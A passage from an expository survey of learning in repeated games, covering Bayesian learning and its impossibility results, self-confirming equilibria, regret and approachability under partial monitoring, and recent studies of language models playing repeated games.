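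The theorem needs one condition on these beliefs. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution over infinite plays that the actual strategies produce, and $\mu^i$ the distribution that player $i$ expects. Then for every set $A$ of plays,

$$\mu(A) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu^i(A) > 0 .$$

Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity. A belief satisfies it if it contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

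The condition applies to infinite plays, so player 1 can violate it even if he gives every finite history a positive probability. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin at every stage, and player 1 is certain that the coin lands heads with probability 51%. In the long run the coin will almost surely land heads half the time, which player 1 considers impossible. No amount of evidence will correct his mistake, because he gives no probability to any other bias.

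If the beliefs satisfy the condition, the players' forecasts eventually become accurate. With a grain of truth, a short calculation shows why. Let $w$ be the probability that player 1 initially gives to the true strategies. Player 1 then gives every history at least $w$ times its true probability. Each bad forecast tends to lower the probability player 1 gives to what actually happens, relative to its true probability, so there cannot be many bad forecasts. The expected number of stages at which player 1 misjudges the probability of some next action by $\eta$ or more is at most

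$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{2\eta^2} .$$

For $w = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is about 230 stages. The bound does not restrict when these stages occur. If player 2 plans to change behaviour after a million stages, some of the bad forecasts may come then.

Kalai and Lehrer's second conclusion is that the play eventually comes close to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The strategies themselves need not be close to an equilibrium. For example, suppose both players cooperate unconditionally, each believing that the other is using grim trigger. If they are patient enough, each is playing a best response to that belief, and they cooperate forever. Their actual strategies are not an equilibrium, since either player could defect and go unpunished. But two players who both used grim trigger would be in equilibrium and produce the same play. The proof likewise replaces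 what each player would do after histories that never occur with what the other player believes they would do.

Discounting makes the theorem easier to use. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the stages after the 44th together carry less than 1% of the weight, so a player who can forecast the next 44 stages can choose a nearly optimal plan. Under the long-run average, a correct forecast of the next million stages does not help by itself, and a best response may not exist. Suppose a partner pays player 1 nothing until player 1 asks, and then $1 - 1/k$ at every stage, where $k$ is the stage of the request. Asking one stage later always raises the long-run average, but never asking yields 0. With discounting, there is a best stage at which to ask.

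### Beliefs that conflict with best responses

No player, however open-minded, can learn to predict every opponent. Whatever forecasting rule player 1 uses, player 2 has a strategy that plays left whenever the rule gives left a probability of at most 1/2, and right otherwise. Against this strategy, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 at every stage. A player can therefore learn to predict only some strategies, and Kalai and Lehrer's condition requires the opponent's strategy to be among them.

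Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that letting players expect any reasonably simple strategy fails in many games, because each player's best response is then a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

Nachbar's 1996 draft uses the coin game to illustrate the problem. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes the other is using one of three strategies, and gives each some probability: always showing heads, always showing tails, or tossing a fair coin every time. If player 2 starts with heads, player 1 can rule out that player 2 always shows tails. One best response for player 1 is therefore to repeat player 2's first choice forever. Similarly, one best response for player 2 is to show the opposite of player 1's first choice forever.

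Now suppose both start with heads. From the second stage on, player 1 always shows heads, player 2 always shows tails, and player 1 loses every time. Player 1 has seen player 2 show both heads and tails, which rules out both constant strategies. Player 1 therefore concludes that player 2 is tossing a coin and that no other choice would do better. This play is very different from the only equilibrium of the repeated game, in which both players toss fair coins at every stage.

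Adding more strategies to the list does not help. For any deterministic strategy $s$ of player 1, player 2 has a strategy $s'$ that beats it at every stage. If $s$ is a best response for player 1, player 1 must be so sure that player 2 will not use $s'$ that player 1 could not learn to predict it. But $s'$ is often just $s$ with a few actions renamed, so it is about as simple as $s$ and belongs on any list that has no built-in bias. Nachbar makes this precise with a condition called neutrality, which requires that the list not depend on the payoffs, treat the players alike, and include trivial variants of every strategy on it. If no player has a weakly dominant action (one that is never worse than any other), no beliefs over a neutral list let both players learn to predict every strategy on it and also have a best response on it. This holds for any discount factor in the coin game and rock-paper-scissors,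 and in general it holds for impatient players. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the impossibility to a weaker diversity condition.

Players who start in equilibrium both predict and optimise, so the theorem does not imply that learning must fail. It does show that caution alone cannot explain how players come to be in equilibrium.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to predict only opponents who are themselves choosing best responses, not everything on the list. Suppose two drivers, players 1 and 2, meet on a narrow road every day, and each earns 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. The strategy $s'$ that always picks the wrong side for player 1 also earns player 2 nothing, so player 1 can safely ignore it.

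To find the games in which this reply works, Norman compares two amounts. The first is the most that player 1 can secure with a single fixed action when player 2 plays a best response to it. The second is player 1's minmax level. For the drivers these are 1 and 1/2. In the coin game they are −1 and 0, because player 2's best response hurts player 1. Norman's version of the impossibility result applies only if the first amount is below the second for both players and both are impatient. It therefore covers the coin game but excludes many coordination games.

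Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, weakened absolute continuity until it was necessary as well as sufficient. According to *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nachbar's paradox disappears if equilibrium is a requirement on the players' beliefs rather than on their true strategies. This approach is consistent, but it assumes some of the coordination that learning was supposed to produce.

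Players can also learn with beliefs that they know to be crude. In fictitious play, a rule from the early 1950s, each player best-responds to the past frequencies of the other's actions, as if the other were drawing from a fixed distribution. In the coin game, these frequencies converge to one half. In some larger games they never settle, and Nachbar's draft notes that play can then cycle in ways obvious to an observer but that the players never detect.

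### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Suppose two players always cooperate, each believing that the other is playing grim trigger. Both are wrong, but they never find out because neither ever defects. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) introduced a solution concept that covers such cases. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the actual path of play, but may be wrong about what would happen off it. In the same year, Kalai and Lehrer introduced a similar concept, subjective equilibrium, in which a player's beliefs only have to give the right probabilities for what that player observes.

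With two players and perfect monitoring, wrong beliefs of this kind do not create new outcomes, as the example with grim trigger suggests. With coarser signals they can. Suppose a farmer waters a field every year either from a well or from a river, and a factory upstream either filters its waste or dumps it. Filtering recovers chemicals that the factory can sell. The farmer's payoff comes first:

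| | Factory: filter | Factory: dump |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer: river** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Farmer: well** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side sees only its own payoff. The factory's payoff does not depend on the farmer, so the factory learns nothing about where the water comes from and cannot respond to it. The factory does best by filtering every year.

The farmer, however, is convinced that the factory dumps its waste, and so uses the well. The harvest is worth 1 every year, as the farmer expected. Both are playing best responses to their beliefs, and neither ever observes anything surprising, so the payoffs (1, 2) can last forever. But no Nash equilibrium gives these payoffs. A factory that maximises its long-run average filters in all but a vanishing share of years, so the farmer's best response is to use the river, which gives (3, 2). If the farmer could see the factory's filters, he or she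 would discover the mistake in the first year.

With three or more players, coarse signals can have this effect even if the players see every action that matters to their own payoffs. In the earlier example, the manager cannot tell which of two employees has cheated. If employee 1 believes that the manager would respond to any cheating by favouring employee 2 forever, and employee 2 believes the reverse, both comply and earn 0, and nothing contradicts either belief. No actual strategy of the manager can deter both employees at these payoffs, because their equilibrium payoffs must add up to at least 2.

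In this example, the two employees disagree about a response to the same event. Levine and Fudenberg added a consistency condition to exclude such disagreements and stated that this condition, together with some others on beliefs, guarantees a Nash equilibrium outcome. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and corrected the theorem with a stronger condition. The stronger condition holds automatically if the players can always see who deviated, so the theorem still covers repeated games with perfect monitoring.

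### When a single experiment is irreversible

The farmer could discover the truth by using the river once. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 10% chance that the factory always filters and a 90% chance that it always dumps. Trying the river then lowers this year's expected harvest by 0.7, but has a 10% chance of raising every later harvest from 1 to 3. A farmer who discounts the future will try it only if $0.2\,\delta > 0.7\,(1-\delta)$, which means $\delta > 7/9$. However patient such a farmer is, they will not try the river if they are pessimistic enough about the factory.

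The experiment does not lower the farmer's long-run average payoff. The farmer can even repeat it forever at ever longer intervals, like the tests in Baños's strategies, in case the factory changes its behaviour.

Such tests are harmless because the factory does not react to them. *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two opponents who do react. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each −5. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 10, and the cooperator gets −10. The first opponent repeats the learner's first action forever, and the second plays the opposite of that action forever.

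| Learner's first action | Best average against the first opponent | Best average against the second opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | −5 |
| Defect | −5 | 10 |

To earn 10, the learner defects at every later stage against an opponent who now always cooperates. The learner sees every action and so can soon tell which opponent they are facing, but only after their first action has fixed the best average they can earn. If the learner cooperates first with probability $p$, the best expected averages against the two opponents are $15p - 5$ and $10 - 15p$, so the most the learner can guarantee against both is 2.5.

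The payoff from the experiment does not affect the long-run average, but the opponent's reaction to it lasts forever. Regret as defined earlier does not count this reaction, because it holds the opponent's actual moves fixed. A learner who cooperated first against the second opponent and then defected forever has almost no such regret, although they earn −5 instead of 10. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore look for learning algorithms that are in equilibrium with each other.

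### Forgiving partners

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that learning can be impossible even if the opponent always forgives the learner's past actions. In their model, a learner called Alice knows her own payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and sees every action of her partner Bob, but she does not know his strategy $\varphi$. When she uses strategy $\pi$, her value $V(\pi,\varphi)$ is the lower limit of her expected average payoffs.

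Alice has a finite set $E$ of alternatives, called experts, and her adaptive regret is

$$R = \max_{e \in E} V(e, \varphi) - V(\pi, \varphi) .$$

The comparison accounts for Bob's reactions, because $V(e,\varphi)$ is what Alice would have earned if she had followed expert $e$ from the start and Bob had responded to that. No strategy can avoid this kind of regret against both opponents in the prisoner's dilemma.

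To exclude such opponents, Loftin and Oliehoek require Bob's strategy to be open-ended. For each expert $e$ there must be a number $\mu_e$ such that

$$V(e, \varphi \mid h) = \mu_e \quad \text{for every history } h .$$

Whatever Alice has done so far, if she switches to $e$ for good, her long-run average will be $\mu_e$. No mistake is irreversible.

Earlier algorithms guaranteed no adaptive regret under a stronger assumption, which also limits how long Alice needs to evaluate an expert. The strategic experts algorithm of Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo (2003), for example, requires that the average from following $e$ for $s$ stages be within $c\,s^{-r}$ of $\mu_e$ in expectation, with the same constants $c$ and $r > 1/4$ after every history. Fictitious play violates this assumption. If the two drivers have both kept left for 1,000 days, a driver who uses fictitious play won't move to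 the right until the other has kept right for about 1,000 days. The wait grows with the length of the history but always ends, so in games where both players have the same payoffs, fictitious play is open-ended with respect to fixed actions.

The impossibility theorem is as follows. For every $N \ge 3$ there are a game with $N$ actions for each player and a finite set $E$ such that, for every learning algorithm Alice could use and every $\delta$ between 0 and $(N-2)/N$, Bob has an open-ended strategy that gives her an adaptive regret of at least

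$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^2 .$$

Here $\delta$ is a small error that Bob can choose, not a discount factor. The game is a coordination game that pays Alice 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. The experts are her $N$ fixed actions. Ignoring $\delta$, her regret can be as high as 0.32 with ten actions, and the bound approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows.

Suppose there are ten actions, and Alice's algorithm always settles on one of them eventually. Bob chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that he still chooses at random, except that whenever Alice has just played the action she was least likely to settle on, he plays it too. She would earn 1 a stage by switching to that action, but she has usually settled on a different one and earns 1/10.

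Now suppose Alice never settles. Each time she changes her action, Bob works out how long she is likely to keep the new one and chooses at random until that time has passed. If she kept it longer, he would match her until she changed it. She would therefore average 1 in the long run by keeping any action forever, but she almost always switches before Bob starts matching her, and again averages about 1/10. Bob can make the chance that she ever keeps an action long enough for him to match it as small as he likes by waiting longer each time. The full theorem combines the two constructions, because an algorithm may settle in some cases and not in others.

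In both cases Alice gets about 1/10, her minmax level, which she can secure without learning anything about Bob. Vanishing experiments do not help her get more, because an experiment is informative only if it lasts long enough, and Bob keeps increasing the length required.

The theorem lets Bob design his strategy around Alice's algorithm, so it does not show that a single partner can defeat every learner. If Alice's algorithm can randomly decide whether it ever settles, Bob's strategy may also be impossible to compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm succeeds against all computable open-ended partners. If Bob shares Alice's payoffs, defeating her also hurts him, as it does the driver who always picks the wrong side. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners whose reactions make sense given their own goals and beliefs, much as Norman does for Bayesian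 players.

### Language models as players

In 2026, several researchers studied repeated games between language models, where they could examine a player's inferences separately from its actions.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In its repeated games with two actions, the prompt gave the model both players' payoffs and the complete history of actions. The opponent drew each action from a fixed distribution that the model could not see. This is an easy case of perfect monitoring with an unknown strategy, because the opponent never reacts and experiments are harmless.

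Sobotka and colleagues trained linear predictors to recover the opponent's distribution from the model's internal activations just before it chose an action. They call the recovered distribution the model's internal belief. It was closer to the true distribution than the one the model output when prompted for it directly. For this quantity, though, a linear predictor trained on the history did nearly as well, since the past frequency of each action is a good estimate.

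The models made poor use of the information. In about 95% of games, a best response to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, such responses would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over its actual play, which covered only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations to represent a different opponent, the models' choices moved in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt affected the choices more but did not reliably raise payoffs.

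Learning also got worse as a game went on. In a version with two possible types of opponent, Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's internal belief with the change given by Bayes' rule. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial level. In later rounds, the models also changed their beliefs too little in response to new evidence.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, is more optimistic and extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to language models. Kang's agents draw one hypothesis about the opponents' strategies at random from their updated beliefs and respond to it, rather than calculating an exact best response. As the beliefs concentrate, the responses become nearly optimal along the actual play, which then approaches that of a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes discounting,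 perfect monitoring, a grain of truth and a game outside the class in which Norman's impossibility persists. A second version lets the agents learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations.

Kang tested the idea with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B playing each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game of marketing promotions. One group used the model as it is, a second predicted only the opponent's next action and responded to it, and a third sampled a whole strategy and planned ahead. The simulations agreed with the theory that predicting one step ahead is often enough to reach an equilibrium of the stage game, but that agents need to plan ahead to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments. The theorem still depends on its assumptions about belief. The models that Sobotka and colleagues examined moved away from Bayes' rule within ten rounds,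 even against opponents who never changed.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) varied what the agents could see. In one game, copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. With two identical bidders, the equilibrium bid is 0.5 and earns each of them 0.5, but if both bid 0.1, they still share the resource equally and each earn 0.9. Over repeated runs of ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids and approached the best joint outcome. The prompt encouraged this by explaining the benefit of lower bids and advising the agents to signal cooperation and punish exploitation.

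When there are only two bidders, one who knows the total can subtract their own bid to find the other's. With more bidders, the total no longer reveals who bid what. Yao and colleagues report that larger groups still cooperated when they could see every individual bid, but did not approach the best joint outcomes when they saw only the total. The agents who saw only the total also did not know how many opponents they had, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hiding individual bids. These agents wrote that they could not estimate the group's total payoff without knowing the number of opponents, and so gave it less weight.

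## From 1999: regret when only signals are seen

A player who cannot work out the others' strategies can still check how much better a single action would have done. Let $a_t$ and $y_t$ be the actions of players 1 and 2 at stage $t$. Player 1's regret after $T$ stages is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(a, y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(a_t, y_t) .$$

Regret vanishes if, whatever player 2 does, the average regret $R_T/T$ eventually stays below any given positive number.

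If player 1's regret vanishes, the lower limit of player 1's average payoff is at least the minmax level $v$, as in Baños's theorem. Whatever the frequencies of player 2's actions, some fixed action of player 1 earns at least $v$ against them, so player 1's average is at least $v - R_T/T$. The average can be much higher if player 2 is not hostile. In the earlier game, where player 1 earns 3 at top left, 1 at bottom right and 0 elsewhere, the value is 3/4. If player 2 plays left at 60% of the stages, always playing top earns 1.8 on average, and so does a player with vanishing regret.

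Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews exponential weights, a standard method that makes average regret vanish but requires player 1 to see what every action would have earned. Player 1 draws each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total that the action would have earned so far. With $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$, a suitable growth factor keeps the expected average regret below $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. In the example, this bound is 0.005 after a million stages. A player who sees only their own payoff can still keep total regret to order $\sqrt{kT}$, according to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012).

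### When the best action stays hidden

Suppose player 1 knows the payoff table but sees neither player 2's actions nor any payoffs. Then the share $p$ of stages at which player 1 plays top cannot depend on what player 2 does. If player 2 always plays left, top would have earned 3 per stage and player 1 earns $3p$, so the average regret is $3 - 3p$. If player 2 always plays right, bottom would have earned 1 per stage and player 1 earns $1-p$, so the average regret is $p$. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at $p = 3/4$, where both equal 3/4. So whatever player 1 does, total regret grows in proportion to $T$ in at least one of the two cases.

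Trying to keep regret low can also reduce player 1's payoff. With $p = 3/4$, player 1 earns only 1/4 per stage if player 2 always plays right, whereas $p = 1/4$ guarantees 3/4 per stage whatever player 2 does.

Aldo Rustichini proposed a different benchmark in 1999. Group player 2's mixed actions by the signals they produce. For each mixed action $y$, list the probabilities of player 1's signals, once for every action that player 1 could take. This list is called the flag of $y$, written $\phi(y)$. Player 1 can estimate the flag by trying every action often enough, but no amount of experimenting separates two mixed actions with the same flag. Rustichini therefore judges each of player 1's mixed actions $x$ by its worst payoff within the group:

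$$\rho(x, \mu) = \min \{\, u_1(x, y) : \phi(y) = \mu \,\} .$$

The benchmark for the flag $\mu$ is $B(\mu) = \max_x \rho(x, \mu)$. Regret in Rustichini's sense is $T$ times the benchmark for the average flag of player 2's actual moves, minus player 1's total payoff.

In the game without signals, left and right have the same flag, so the benchmark is the value of the game, 3/4, which player 1 can guarantee by playing top with probability 1/4. Either action alone has a worst payoff of 0, so player 1 has to compare mixtures. If each column produced its own signal, every mixed action of player 2 would have its own flag, and the benchmark would be the payoff of player 1's best action in hindsight.

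Most games lie between these extremes. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2011), in *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring*, give an example in which player 1 learns whether player 2 chose right, but cannot tell left from middle:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The flag amounts to the share $q$ of stages at which player 2 plays right. If player 1 tosses a fair coin, left and middle both give 0 on average, so player 1 earns $2.5q$. Always playing bottom earns at least $3q - (1-q) = 4q - 1$. The benchmark is the larger of these two amounts, which is $2.5q$ up to $q = 2/3$ and $4q - 1$ above it. At $q = 0.4$ the benchmark is 1. If player 2 chose left at all the other stages, top would have earned 1.4, but player 1 cannot find this out.

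### Steering an average into a target set

To reach this benchmark, player 1 has to track both their payoff and the flag. A 1956 theorem by Blackwell deals with such cases. Let each pair of actions produce a vector of payoffs $r(a, y)$ instead of a single number. A set $C$ of vectors is approachable if player 1 can make the average vector converge to $C$ whatever player 2 does.

Blackwell gave a test for whether a convex set $C$ is approachable when player 1 sees player 2's actions. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Such a set is approachable if, for every mixed action of player 2, player 1 has a reply whose expected payoff vector lies in $C$. Player 1 can approach $C$ without knowing player 2's mixed action in advance. When the average is outside $C$, player 1 finds the nearest point of $C$ and draws the line through it perpendicular to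 the shortest path from the average to $C$. Player 1 then chooses a mixed action whose expected payoff vector lies on the same side of this line as $C$, whatever player 2 does. If no payoff vector is longer than $M$, the average of the expected vectors is within $2M/\sqrt{T}$ of $C$ after $T$ stages.

Perchet (2011), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, found the corresponding test for players who see only signals. For every flag, player 1 must have a single reply that works against all the mixed actions with that flag. In symbols, a closed convex set $C$ is approachable exactly when

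$$\text{for every flag } \mu \text{ there is an } x \text{ such that } r(x, y) \in C \text{ for all } y \text{ with } \phi(y) = \mu .$$

The reply $x$ may depend on $y$ itself in Blackwell's test, but only on the flag here. The two tests are equivalent under perfect monitoring, because the flag then reveals $y$.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no single reply works for some flag. Player 2 can restrict themselves to mixed actions with that flag, and player 1's signals then have the same probabilities whichever of these player 2 picks. If player 2 knows player 1's strategy, player 2 can calculate how often player 1 will use each action over the next $n$ stages and pick the mixed action that takes the average furthest from $C$.

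For the other direction, Perchet constructs a strategy that uses a finite list of mixtures. Each mixture that player 1 uses at a share of the stages that does not shrink to zero is nearly the best reply to the average flag at those stages, so the average vector at those stages is close to $C$. The overall average is a weighted average of such vectors, and $C$ is convex, so the overall average is also close to $C$. In *On a unified framework for approachability in games with or without signals* (2013), Perchet and Quincampoix later found a necessary and sufficient condition for sets that are not convex.

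Rustichini's benchmark passes Perchet's test. Let the vector consist of player 1's payoff and the flag $\mu$, and let $C$ contain all such vectors in which the payoff is at least $B(\mu)$. For each flag $\mu$, the mixture that attains the benchmark gives player 1 at least $B(\mu)$ against every $y$ that produces that flag.

Mannor and colleagues turn this into a practical strategy for player 1. They divide the game into blocks, and player 1 uses one mixture per block except at a few stages, when player 1 picks an action at random. Dividing each observed frequency by the probability of the action that produced it gives an unbiased estimate of the flag. In a game of a million stages, the blocks are about 4,000 stages long, and player 1 experiments at about 6% of all stages. The average shortfall is at most of order $T^{-1/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. Mannor and colleagues note that another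 strategy of Perchet's achieves $T^{-1/3}$, the best possible order in general.

### A set that neither player controls

With full information and a convex target, Blackwell showed that one of the players always gets their way. Either player 1 can approach the set, or player 2 can keep the average at least some fixed distance away from it in the long run. Perchet gives a game without signals in which neither is true:

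| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 |

If player 1 plays top with probability $t$ and player 2 plays right with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $t + q - 1$. Player 1 wants the average to be between 0 and 1/2. If they knew $q$, they could choose $t = 1 - q$ and get an expected payoff of exactly 0. Without signals, they must choose $t$ without knowing $q$, and as $q$ varies from 0 to 1, the expected payoff covers an interval of length 1, twice as long as the target. Even with the best choice, $t = 3/4$, the expected payoff can be as low as −1/4 or as high as 3/4. For any fixed horizon, player 2 can therefore keep the expected average at least 1/4 away from the target.

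But player 2 cannot keep the average away from the target forever. Suppose player 1 alternates between blocks of top and blocks of bottom, each much longer than all the earlier blocks combined. Top's payoff is never below 0 and bottom's is never above 0, so the average is at least about 0 after each block of tops and at most about 0 after each block of bottoms. Late in the game a single stage hardly moves the average, so it must pass close to 0 in between. This happens infinitely often, although player 1 never knows when. The distance from the target therefore has a lower limit of 0, but its upper limit may be positive. Lehrer's lower equilibria use ever longer blocks in the same way.

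Player 1 could achieve either half of this goal on its own. Always playing top keeps the average at or above 0, and always playing bottom keeps it below 1/2. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2013), in *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring*, prove that signals never matter for targets with a single boundary of this kind, such as "an average of at least $v$", because a player who knows the payoff table can secure their minmax level without seeing anything. Signals matter when player 1 must meet several such requirements at once.

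### Four rates of growth

Rustichini's benchmark is a lower target that player 1 can reach. Researchers in machine learning have mostly kept the original target, the best action in hindsight, and asked how fast regret must grow under given signals. In their standard model, player 1 knows the payoffs and the signalling rule, and player 2 fixes all moves in advance.

A game about spam illustrates all the possible answers. Player 1 sorts emails and loses 1 for each wrong guess, but never finds out which guesses were wrong. Player 1 can also pay an expert an amount $c$ to classify an email correctly.

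| | Spam | Not spam | What player 1 learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mark as spam** | 0 | 1 | nothing |
| **Let through** | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| **Ask the expert** | $c$ | $c$ | the truth |

Suppose $c = 1$, so that asking costs as much as a wrong guess. Player 1 has to sort a million emails. Either 51% or 49% of them, chosen at random, are spam. Always guessing the less common type costs an average of 0.02 more per email than always guessing the more common one. A player who never asks must expect a regret of at least 10,000 in one of the two cases. Asking about only 1,000 emails is not enough to tell the cases apart, because the share of spam in such a sample typically misses the true share by 1.6 percentage points. With 10,000 questions the typical error is 0.5 points, which is usually small enough. But each question costs about 0.5 more than a good guess, so the questions add about 5,000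 to the regret.

In general, let the share of spam be $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. Finding out which it is takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ questions, each with a fixed cost, while not finding out costs about $\varepsilon T$. The two costs are of the same order when

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon T, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon = T^{-1/3},$$

and both are then of order $T^{2/3}$. Player 2 can always choose this $\varepsilon$, so regret cannot grow more slowly. Player 1 can match this rate by asking about $T^{2/3}$ emails in any case. That determines the share of spam to within about $T^{-1/3}$, so any remaining mistake costs at most about $T^{2/3}$ in total. If the emails need not arrive at random, player 1 has to spread the questions randomly over all $T$ rounds.

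Now suppose the expert charges only 0.3. Asking is then the best action whenever between 30% and 70% of emails are spam. The hard cases lie near the borders of this range. If the share of spam is $0.7 + \varepsilon$ or $0.7 - \varepsilon$, the average costs of asking and of marking everything as spam differ by only $\varepsilon$. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ questions needed to find out which is cheaper now each cost at most $\varepsilon$ more than marking, or $1/\varepsilon$ altogether. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon T$ gives $\varepsilon = T^{-1/2}$ and a regret of order $T^{1/2}$.

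Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use this game to illustrate a theorem about all games with finitely many actions and outcomes. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest regret that player 1 can guarantee always grows at one of four rates:

| Class | Growth of regret | Example in the spam game |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | the expert is free |
| Easy | $T^{1/2}$ | the expert charges at most 1/2 |
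| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | the expert charges more than 1/2 |
| Hopeless | $T$ | there is no expert |

### Local and global observability

The class depends on which actions reveal the differences between costs. Let $L(a, o)$ be the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $o$, and $\Phi(a, o)$ the signal that player 1 then receives. A game is globally observable if for any two actions $a$ and $b$ that could be best, there are numbers $w(c, \sigma)$, one for each action $c$ and signal $\sigma$, such that

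$$L(a, o) - L(b, o) = \sum_{c} w(c, \Phi(c, o)) \quad \text{for every outcome } o .$$

Player 1 can then estimate the difference between $a$ and $b$ from the signals, even without knowing either cost. If player 1 chooses action $c$ with probability $p_c$ and receives the signal $\sigma$, then $w(c, \sigma)/p_c$ equals the difference on average. In the spam game, marking an email costs 1 less than letting it through if it is spam, and 1 more if it is not. The expert's answer is enough to determine this difference, so $w$ can be −1 after "spam", 1 after "not spam" and 0 for the two guesses.

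Local observability is stricter. Two actions are neighbours if each is the only best action for some frequencies of the outcomes and these two ranges share a border. A game is locally observable if player 1 can estimate the difference in payoff between any two neighbours using only those two actions, or others that are equally good wherever the two neighbours tie. Player 1 can then compare neighbours without playing a clearly worse action.

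With an expensive expert, the two guesses are neighbours and neither reveals anything, so the game is only globally observable. With an expert who charges 0.3, each guess is a neighbour of asking, and asking reveals the difference in loss between the two. At a price of exactly 1/2, asking is never the only best action, but it ties with both guesses when half the emails are spam, so player 1 can still ask with little regret. Earlier versions of the theorem left out such actions, and Lattimore and Szepesvári extended it to cover them.

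The theorem was proved in stages. As *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* recounts, Antonio Piccolboni and Christian Schindelhauer proved in 2001 that a game is either hopeless or has a regret of at most order $T^{3/4}$. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Gábor Lugosi and Gilles Stoltz lowered this bound to $T^{2/3}$ in 2006 and showed that no algorithm can do better in some games. Gábor Bartók and colleagues then identified the four classes. Lattimore and Szepesvári removed the remaining logarithmic factor for easy games in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019).

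### A million rounds

Ignoring constants that depend on the game, the regret after a million rounds is about 10,000 in a hard game and 1,000 in an easy one, or 0.01 and 0.001 per round. In the hard game, a player needs a billion rounds to bring the average regret down to 0.001.

The limit-of-means payoff does not reflect this difference. Average regret tends to 0 in both games, so player 1's long-run average payoff is as high as if they had played the best fixed action throughout. The same would be true if regret grew like $T/\ln T$, which is over 72,000 after a million rounds. This criterion therefore distinguishes only hopeless games from the rest.

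The four classes also depend on the choice of benchmark. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) studies finite games under Rustichini's benchmark, where no game is hopeless and regret never has to grow faster than $T^{2/3}$. Lattimore also constructed a game in which regret grows like $T^{4/7}$, which is about 2,700 after a million rounds.

In that game, player 1 can find an optimal action by learning the sign of either of two unknown numbers, $u$ and $v$. Some actions reveal both numbers but always incur large regret. Others reveal only $u$, and their regret is small if $u$ and $v$ are both close to 0. Player 1 first plays the actions that reveal both numbers for about $T^{4/7}$ rounds, which measures each number to within $T^{-2/7}$. If neither sign is clear, both numbers are at most about $T^{-2/7}$ in absolute value. The actions that reveal only $u$ then add only about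 $T^{-2/7}$ regret per round, so player 1 can play them for $T^{6/7}$ rounds and measure $u$ to within $T^{-3/7}$. If the sign of $u$ is still unclear, a wrong guess adds at most about $T^{-3/7}$ regret per round. Each step adds about $T^{4/7}$ regret in total. Lattimore conjectures that longer chains of this kind produce the exponents 8/15, 16/31 and so on, and that no others lie strictly between 1/2 and 2/3.

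### Linear games and contexts

The four-class theorem also fails for the original benchmark if there are infinitely many outcomes. Lattimore shows that for every exponent from 1/2 to 1, some such game has regret that grows essentially as the number of rounds raised to that exponent. Two recent lines of work recover the familiar rates by adding structure.

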